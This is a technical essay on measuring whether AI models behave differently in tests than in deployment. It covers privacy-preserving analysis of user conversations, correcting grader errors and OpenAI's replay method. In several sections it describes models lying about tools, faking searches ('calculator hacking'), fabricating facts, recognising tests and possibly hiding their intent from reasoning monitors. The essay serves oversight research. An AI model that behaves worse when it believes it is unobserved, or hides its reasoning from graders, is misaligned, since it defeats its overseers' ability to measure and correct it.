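Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only the aggregated output.

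Outside researchers have reached different conclusions about the protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and concluded that layering heuristic safeguards does not adequately protect users' data. For the pilot, Anthropic gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data it planned to release. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the group identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

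### Counting without clusters

OpenAI uses a shorter pipeline, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Software removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information from ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the last response in each one for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The researchers published only rates and statistical comparisons. They analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They mainly wanted to forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations, and needed real deployment rates to check the forecasts.

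This design has clear advantages over clustering for measuring the gap. It counts each behaviour directly, and for kinds of misbehaviour such as deception the grader also reads the model's chain of thought. Its privacy protection is harder to assess. The events described in a conversation can identify someone even after every name is removed, and Williams and colleagues do not report how often the removal step misses something, whereas the Clio paper gives a leak rate for each stage.

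Removing identifiers does little harm when a grader labels a response the model has already written. It could matter more if the developer reuses the conversation as a prompt, because gaps in place of names might look like signs of a test.

### Differential privacy

Safeguards like Clio's make leaks less likely, but they give no provable limit on what someone could learn from the output. Differential privacy does. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single conversation, and let $M$ be a partly random procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

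$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a particular conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that conversation was in the data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. A looser version of the guarantee, common in practice, allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit.

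For a count, the usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. One conversation changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, with scale $1/\varepsilon$. The noise is larger than $t$ in either direction with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, and 95% of the time it stays within about $3/\varepsilon$. Suppose a grader finds ten cases of some behaviour:

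| $\varepsilon$ | Noise (95% of the time) | Published count if the true count is 10 | Published count if the true count is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | 7 to 13 | 9,997 to 10,003 |
| 0.5 | ±6 | 4 to 16 | 9,994 to 10,006 |
| 0.1 | ±30 | −20 to 40 | 9,970 to 10,030 |

A count of ten is already uncertain by about ±6, because another sample of the same size would contain a different number of cases. The noise added at $\varepsilon = 1$ widens that uncertainty by only about a tenth. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, readers cannot tell from the published count whether there were ten cases or none.

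In practice the noise often has to be larger. The definition above protects a single conversation, and protecting a user who contributes up to ten conversations takes ten times the noise, or ±30 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The privacy loss also adds up across published numbers. If a company releases counts for 20 behaviours and wants an overall $\varepsilon$ of 1, the simplest method gives each count an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, which raises the noise on each to ±60 even when protecting only a single conversation.

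The noise obscures common behaviours much less than rare ones. In the earlier example of an equivalence test, a model misbehaved in 5.2% of 10,300 deployment transcripts, or about 536. Noise of ±3 moves that rate by 0.03 percentage points, while noise of ±60 moves it by 0.6 points, more than half of the test's 1-point margin. Only the deployment count needs noise, since the test transcripts contain no users' data. Evaluators know the exact distribution of the noise, so they can account for it in the confidence interval for the gap between the test and deployment rates.

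*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to a pipeline much like Clio's. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such systems, a model extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. Urania then adds noise to the size of each cluster and to its keyword counts. It describes each cluster using the cluster's common keywords, so a phrase that only one user wrote is unlikely to appear in the description. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google researchers used Urania to study what people ask Google's image generator for. They report that evaluators in Urania's own tests preferred its cluster summaries to ones written without differential privacy.

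Measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment requires more than a good overview of topics. *SHIP* notes that existing methods mostly release noisy counts for one attribute at a time. A reader would learn how many conversations were about coding and how many involved cheating, but not how often the model cheated on coding tasks. Comparing deployment with tests on the same kinds of task requires that combined count, which is smaller than either total and so is distorted more by the noise.

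### What the other safeguards cost the measurement

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If a company drops every cluster with fewer than 100 conversations from a sample of 250,000, a behaviour has to occur in at least 1 in 2,500 conversations to appear. In OpenAI's production data for GPT-5.4, 14 of the 20 tracked behaviours were rarer than 1 in 2,500 responses. Even a more common behaviour can be missed if conversations are clustered by topic. For example, a model's lies about tools will be scattered among clusters about recipes, tax questions and debugging.

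A tally over the whole sample avoids most of this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for its replay experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is set by the amount of data rather than by a privacy rule. A company can still withhold small tallies, but readers can sometimes work them out from the published ones. In Anthropic's example, a cluster of 100 conversations with 70% "low" and 29% "medium" frustration must contain one with "high" frustration.

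Summaries discard evidence that a grader needs. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers information that the model presents as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it is not. No one could tell that from an honest mistake by reading a two-sentence summary. The grader must see the full transcript, so the analyst must choose the question before the summary replaces the transcript. Answering a new question later requires running the pipeline again on the original conversations, if the company still has them.

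The accuracy of the labels is also hard to check. In Anthropic's pilot, neither the outside researchers nor Anthropic's staff could read the conversations behind a cluster. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the labels with the text. But some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

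A labelling model asked to criticise the assistant's conduct in every conversation will find something to criticise even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to offer an explicit "nothing notable" option or to select the conversations with a separate classifier first. Clio's prompts for naming clusters also encourage the model to describe harm clearly, and the descriptions sometimes overstate it. An evaluator who used such a pipeline on deployment traffic and an ordinary grader on tests could find a gap in misbehaviour that came entirely from the labelling. Using the same grader for both helps, but its error rate can still differ between deployment and tests. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of deployment transcripts and 0.3% of test transcripts, a model that behaves the same in both will appear to misbehave more often in deployment, by about 0.2 percentage points.

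The final review before release can also remove evidence of misbehaviour. In each pilot study, Anthropic altered or withheld clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations because the clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it can leave readers with less information about cases where the safeguards may have failed.

### The traffic outside the sample

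The larger problem is which conversations enter the pipeline at all. Williams and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history.
- Conversations by OpenAI's employees.
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.
- The API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.
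- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- Conversations with file attachments, which their pipeline could not process.

They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Anthropic's pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and its coding transcripts came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Most of these exclusions respect users' choices or business customers' expectations, and they bias the estimate only if the model behaves differently in the excluded traffic. For users who opted out, any difference probably comes from what they ask, because the model usually cannot detect a privacy setting. People who choose a Temporary Chat, for example, may make more sensitive requests, and the sample would then contain too few such requests.

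Some of the other differences are visible to the model. An API request often comes with another company's instructions and tools, and sometimes no person reads the result. A coding agent may work for hours without supervision. If a model behaves worse when it infers that no one is watching, an unattended overnight job seems more likely to trigger this than a chat with an attentive user. Public documents in the training data could also have taught the model which products a company reviews. Attachments matter too, because a messy, authentic spreadsheet is good evidence that a real person needs help. The missing conversations may therefore include many in which the model has the least reason to suspect a test.

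No published result shows that models behave worse in the excluded traffic, and they may behave better there. Researchers run many of their tests through the API, so a bare API request may look more like a test than an ordinary chat does. But an analyst cannot assume that the excluded traffic resembles the sample. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models in four setups, from a plain chatbot to one whose prompt asked the model to help users check its answers. That prompt raised one model's score for such help to the maximum and left another's unchanged. The study covered only 180 transcripts and did not measure misbehaviour, but it suggests that a correction worked out on one model may not apply to another.

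### Reaching or bounding the missing share

Business customers could grade their own traffic. The developer would supply a fixed grader, and each customer would run it on its own servers and share only the number of transcripts and the number of flags. The developer could pool these counts, with added noise if customers wanted it. Participation would be voluntary, however, and a company whose product misleads people has little reason to report it. Customers also usually lack access to the model's raw chain of thought. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by grading replayed WildChat conversations with and without the reasoning. For kinds of misbehaviour such as deception, the estimates differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader saw the reasoning and 3.1 when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not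 show that graders can do without the reasoning.

A developer can also analyse its own employees' use of its models. Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's employees, much as the UK AI Security Institute used transcripts of its own work with Claude Code. The employee sessions include the long, tool-heavy tasks that the main sample lacks. But an agent working in the code of the company that built it may well infer that the company is watching, so these sessions are a poor substitute for those of outside users.

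For safety investigations, Anthropic has run Clio on some of the excluded API traffic without minimum cluster sizes or the final leak audit, and only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. A company could publish a single rate from such a run without exposing anyone, though the rate would still leave out customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data.

For whatever remains, the evaluator can calculate how much it could change the conclusion. If the sample represents a share $s$ of all deployment tasks, the overall gap is

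$$G = s\,G_{\text{in}} + (1-s)\,G_{\text{out}},$$

where $G_{\text{in}}$ is the gap in the analysed traffic and $G_{\text{out}}$ the gap in the rest. Suppose the sample represents 60% of tasks and shows no gap. Without further assumptions, the bounds on the overall gap are very wide. If the model misbehaves on 5% of the excluded tasks in tests, its deployment rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100%. The gap there then lies between −5 and +95 points, and the overall gap between −2 and +38.

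It is more useful to ask how large the gap in the excluded traffic would have to be to change the conclusion. With a margin of 1 point, the overall gap stays within the margin unless the gap in the missing 40% exceeds 2.5 points in either direction. The evaluator can then judge whether a gap that large is plausible. This calculation requires the share $s$, but Williams and colleagues report how many conversations they analysed and not what fraction of OpenAI's traffic these represent. Each additional source of data makes the conclusion harder to overturn. For example, if customers responsible for half of the missing traffic graded their own conversations and found no gap, the gap in the remaining 20% of all traffic would have to exceed 5 points.

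## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs in deployment

Dividing the number of a grader's flags by the number of deployment transcripts it graded gives the flagged rate. This differs from the behaviour's true rate because graders make mistakes. For a rare behaviour, the error can exceed the true rate, and much of the misbehaviour that developers track is rare. The graders that Williams and colleagues used flagged harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4 production traffic, and self-harm content in 3.7.

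### How grader errors distort a low rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.05% of conversations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million conversations, 500 contain misbehaviour, and the grader flags 450 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,500 clean ones, which is about 1,000. The grader therefore flags 0.145% of all conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of the conversations it flags contain misbehaviour.

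False alarms cause nearly all of this distortion. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They note that missed cases can lower the estimate only by a limited fraction, here a tenth, while false alarms can make a low rate look twice as high or more. They therefore write the grader's prompt to minimise false alarms while still catching enough real cases.

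If the evaluator knows both error rates, simple algebra removes the distortion. Let $r$ be the true rate, $f$ the flagged rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from real cases that the grader catches and clean transcripts that it gets wrong:

$$f = Se \cdot r + (1 - Sp)(1 - r).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

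$$r = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

In the example this is (0.00145 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.05%, as it should be.

A small error in the estimated specificity can cause a large error in the corrected rate. If the evaluator believes that specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%, the corrected rate is 0.106%, about twice the true rate. With an estimate of 99.85%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Telling these values apart takes a lot of human labelling. If the grader wrongly flags one of 1,000 transcripts that people have labelled clean, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 99.4% to 99.997%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.158%. Those labels barely narrow the range, since the flagged rate and the sensitivity already imply that the true rate is at most 0.161%.

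Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of graded transcripts, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of clean transcripts and real cases that people have labelled. When $r$ is small, $r^2$ nearly eliminates the uncertainty about sensitivity, so 100 labelled cases are plenty. The uncertainty about specificity keeps almost its full weight. To get an interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.07% in the example, people would have to label about 124,000 clean transcripts, however many the grader has processed.

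Published corrections show the same weakness. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. One of its specificity estimates rested on three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with that estimate were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets a corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate falls below the grader's false-alarm rate. This is reasonable for a point estimate, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that the behaviour never occurs. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate, compared with about two-thirds in the example.

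A very low flagged rate limits the number of false alarms, because they cannot outnumber the flags. OpenAI's self-harm grader raised 3.7 flags per 100,000 on GPT-5.4's traffic, so its specificity there must have been at least about 99.996%. We cannot tell from the rate alone how many of those flags were correct. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders, but they report the graders' output without correcting it for errors.

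### Using a human-labelled subsample

Instead of estimating the two error rates separately, an evaluator can have people label a random sample of the transcripts that the grader has processed, and measure its average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. Let $g = 1$ if the grader flags a transcript and $y = 1$ if a person finds the behaviour in it. With $N$ graded transcripts and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

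$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - g_i).$$

The method doesn't depend on how the grader works, but the labelled transcripts must be a random sample of the traffic in question, and the human labels must be correct. Someone also has to read the transcripts, so the sample can include only traffic that privacy rules allow people to read.

Suppose people label 20,000 of the million conversations and find ten real cases. The grader caught nine of these and raised 20 false alarms. Its average error is (1 − 20) / 20,000, or −0.095 percentage points. Adding this to the flagged rate of 0.145% gives an estimated true rate of 0.05%.

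Unfortunately, the grader has made the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 0.023 points, whereas the human labels alone would have given 0.016, because the false alarms add more noise than the correct flags remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat r = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n),$$

where $\bar y$ is the rate that people found in the sample, and $\bar g_N$ and $\bar g_n$ are the flagged rates in all the traffic and in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. For a rare behaviour the best weight is close to the share of flags that are right, here 0.31. This lowers the standard error to about 0.013 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 0.024% to 0.076%.

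With a specificity of 99.9%, the grader saves only about 28% of the human labels that would be needed without it. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would save about 74%. Improving the grader may therefore be a better use of money than labelling more transcripts.

### When the count is zero

Sometimes reviewers check every flag and confirm none. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

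$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a behaviour never appears in n randomly sampled conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.003%, which would still allow about 300 cases in ten million conversations.

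The rule assumes that the grader would have caught any case that occurred. With a sensitivity of 90%, the limit rises from 0.003% to 0.0033%, and with 50% it rises to 0.006%. If nobody knows the sensitivity, a count of zero sets no useful limit.

Williams and colleagues handle zeros differently because they compare rates as ratios, and a ratio to zero is undefined. They replace a count of $K$ in $N$ with $(K + \tfrac12)/(N+1)$, which turns zero in 100,000 into 0.0005%. This is a point estimate, not a bound, and is a sixth of the upper limit. For new kinds of misbehaviour they required ten occurrences rather than one, so their detection threshold was about 0.003% even with about 700,000 conversations.

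### Several conversations from one user

All these intervals treat conversations as independent, but conversations from one user tend to be alike. Someone who pressures a coding agent to make failing tests pass will probably do it again tomorrow. If each user contributes $m$ conversations and $\rho$ is the correlation between two conversations from the same user, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

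$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. A sample of 100,000 conversations is then as precise as about 36,000 independent ones, so the interval is 1.7 times as wide. The upper limit after a count of zero also rises, from 0.003% to about 0.008%. The effect is larger when a few heavy users supply much of the traffic. Benchmarks have a similar problem when evaluators sample many answers to each question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, cites a finding that allowing for this can more than triple the standard errors.

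A cluster bootstrap does not require estimating the correlation. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the conversations of each user drawn, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combined this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction, redrawing its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times and, each time, also redrawing the grader's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in both. The method fails when the count is zero, because every redrawn sample also contains zero cases. It also requires knowing which conversations belong to the same user, so a pipeline that removes account identifiers has to replace each one with a random code.

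### Sampling where the behaviour is likely

When a behaviour is rare, nearly all the transcripts in a random sample will not contain it, so most of the labelling effort finds nothing. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, labels a larger share of the groups where the behaviour is more likely, and then weights each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents. The grader's flags can define the groups.

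In the running example, the grader flags 1,450 conversations and leaves 998,550 unflagged. Suppose people label half of the flagged ones and one in 100 of the rest, about 10,700 in all, and find 225 cases in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged case counts for two and the unflagged one for 100:

$$225 \times 2 + 1 \times 100 = 550 \text{ cases, or } 0.055\%.$$

The unweighted rate in the labelled sample is 2.1%, about 40 times too high. This design has a standard error of about 0.007 percentage points, roughly half that of PPI++, which used almost twice as many labels. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from cases that the grader missed. Even if people had found none in the 9,986 unflagged conversations they read, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 300 missed cases among all the unflagged conversations.

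Stratified sampling requires every conversation to have a known, non-zero chance of selection, but the score that guides the selection doesn't have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made their risk score much worse in a simulation, the estimated rate stayed within 0.3% of the true one, though the interval widened by up to 63%. In production, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the labelled sample. Relying on the score too heavily widens the interval, because the few violations with low scores then get very large weights. In another simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

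Importance sampling applies the same reweighting to a model's possible responses instead of to recorded conversations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wanted the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They used a steering vector to make a copy of the model that misbehaves often, sampled $k$ responses $x_i$ from the copy, and calculated

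$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to a response, and $h$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one particular harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 5 in the copy. A thousand samples from the copy will contain about 200 instances, each with a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original would contain none about 90% of the time.

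On five small open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The copy must be able to produce every harmful response that the original could give, which Angell and colleagues ensured by mixing some of the original's probabilities into the copy's. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the grader's errors carry over into the estimates.

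A larger obstacle is that each result applies only to one exact prompt. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of the behaviour in Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate a deployment rate, an evaluator would have to average over many real prompts. Those prompts must also look like deployment to the model, or the estimate will reflect its behaviour in tests, however precise it is.

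### Extrapolating from the tail

Some failures may be too rare to appear in any affordable sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from prompts that come closest to causing them. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

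$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b,$$

where $Q(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger $n$.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If this pattern holds, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but a deployment with millions of prompts would have many.

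Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For specific outputs containing dangerous chemical or biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

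The forecasts assume that the test set is large enough to have reached the straight part of the tail, which is hard to judge from ten points. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. If a model misbehaves only when it believes it is deployed, its scores on tests it recognises may show no sign of this, and a forecast extrapolated from those scores would then miss it too. The method is safer with prompts from earlier deployment traffic, but Jones and colleagues tested it on prompts written by models.

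### Grader errors that do not cancel

If a grader's sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) are the same in tests and in deployment, the difference between the two flagged rates equals the true gap multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. The measured difference therefore understates the true gap but has the right sign.

If the grader misses a larger share of misbehaviour in deployment than in tests, it can hide a real difference between the two rates or even reverse its sign. This may happen because real conversations are often longer and messier than tests, which makes misbehaviour harder to spot. Suppose the grader raises no false alarms but catches 90% of cases in tests and only 60% in deployment. If a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks in tests and 1.5% in deployment, the grader will flag 0.9% of tasks in both.

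Comparing checkpoints before and after invariance training carries a similar risk. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If training leaves the behaviour unchanged but halves the grader's sensitivity, the flagged rate falls by about half and the training appears to have worked.

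Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large such errors can be when comparing two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and their scores put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed the same error rates for both models increased these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction can carry over to new data, but only if the grader's errors depend only on the true label. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

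To test the grader for leniency, people should label random samples from both contexts without seeing its verdicts, and the evaluator should compare its sensitivity and specificity separately. The audit of recommended items shows why both precautions matter. Its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which could have swayed the labellers. Its grader also made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these partly cancelled, so the overall rate shifted by only 4 points. A permutation test can then check whether a difference between contexts is larger than chance would produce, by repeatedly shuffling which transcripts count as tests and deployment.

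A non-significant difference in the grader's error rates does not show that they are equal, and the same applies to the gap itself. On maths questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the graders judged the two models, yet applying the same correction to both produced a gap of 6 to 9 points when the true gap was 0.3. Error rates are harder to compare for rare behaviours. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 real cases in each context. If the behaviour occurs in 0.05% of conversations, getting 200 cases means finding every one in 400,000 conversations. Evaluators can instead insert the same misbehaving responses into deployment and test transcripts and compare how many the grader catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones.

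To test whether the grader has become less sensitive after training, the evaluator needs cases of misbehaviour that can be confirmed without the model's reasoning. For example, tool logs show whether a model ran a check that it claims to have run. The evaluator collects such cases from the checkpoints before and after training and compares the share that the grader flags. If the share has fallen, each checkpoint needs its own human labels and correction, and the interval for the difference has to include the uncertainty from both. This test cannot be used for misbehaviour that only the reasoning reveals, such as presenting a claim as fact just after indicating in the reasoning that it is false. For such misbehaviour, a lower flagged rate after training could mean that the model does it less often or that the reasoning no longer shows it.

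## Replaying deployment conversations to compare like with like

Even perfectly accurate rates from tests and from deployment do not give the observation gap if the tasks behind them differ. Replay avoids this problem by using deployment conversations as the tasks. Williams and colleagues developed it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form the prefix, and delete everything after it.
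2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

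Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a behaviour when model $X$ responds to prefixes from model $Y$'s deployment, and let $r(X)$ be the rate in $X$'s own deployment. The forecast of $r(X)$ is $r(X \to Y)$.

If two models respond to the same prefixes, a difference in how often they show a behavior cannot come from what users asked or how long the conversations ran. The response under study cannot have influenced the prefix either, because the prefix leaves out everything the user wrote afterwards. However, model $Y$ wrote the earlier assistant messages in the prefix. If model $X$ would have started lying in its first message, replaying only the third message will not show how those lies would have affected the conversation.

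Replay is a test, since no user is waiting for the answer, but the model's input is a real conversation. If the model has no other sign that it is being tested, it should respond as it would in deployment. Replay therefore estimates how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. To calculate the observation gap, the evaluator also needs the behaviour's rate in recognisable tests on the same tasks.

### How well replay predicted deployment

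Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the limited part of the traffic described earlier. The conversations covered four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed content and the other nine were mostly forms of deception.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions before release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final predictions were still blind to the results.

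They compared replay with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" benchmark, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the production rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the benchmark in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three releases and cover only the nine kinds of disallowed content in the benchmark. Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremist content, for which it had recorded no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay's lead narrows considerably, to 20 of 27 cases against 16 of 27. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

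Replay also predicted the rates fairly well. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 responses, so the high correlation mainly means that replay distinguished common behaviours from rare ones. According to OpenAI, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

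For GPT-5.4, however, replay did not beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of cases observed in $N$ responses. A lower score means that the prediction made the outcome less surprising. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

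This score gives most weight to common behaviours, and replay would have had the better average without one of them, fabricating facts. Replay predicted that its rate would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000 responses, but it rose to 322, so assuming no change was much more accurate. Replay was very accurate on lying about tools, predicting 198 per 100,000 when the rate rose from 65 to 207.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is to be expected, because assuming no change is hard to beat when little changes, and replay adds errors of its own. The result for the larger changes is encouraging for evaluators who need to detect whether training changed a model's behaviour, but replay can also indicate a change where there was almost none.

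The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet when Williams and colleagues searched replays of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, for new misbehaviour, they concluded that this method would have revealed the problem before release. Replay can therefore reveal a behaviour in one model and badly underestimate how often it occurs in the next.

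### Whether models take replays for tests

A replay can stand in for deployment only if the model does not recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing its production conversations, replays of those conversations and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. One monitor searched the chain of thought for verbalized awareness, meaning statements that someone was testing the model's alignment. Another searched for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

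| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalized awareness, in alignment tests | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in production. The detector flagged 5.1% of replays. For verbalized awareness, even a factor of 2.6 would mean fewer than 5 cases in 10,000 replays.

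The detector reads transcripts looking for signs of a test, so its judgements do not show what the model itself noticed while it worked. Many of the signs in the traditional tests were also crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In production, most false alarms came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

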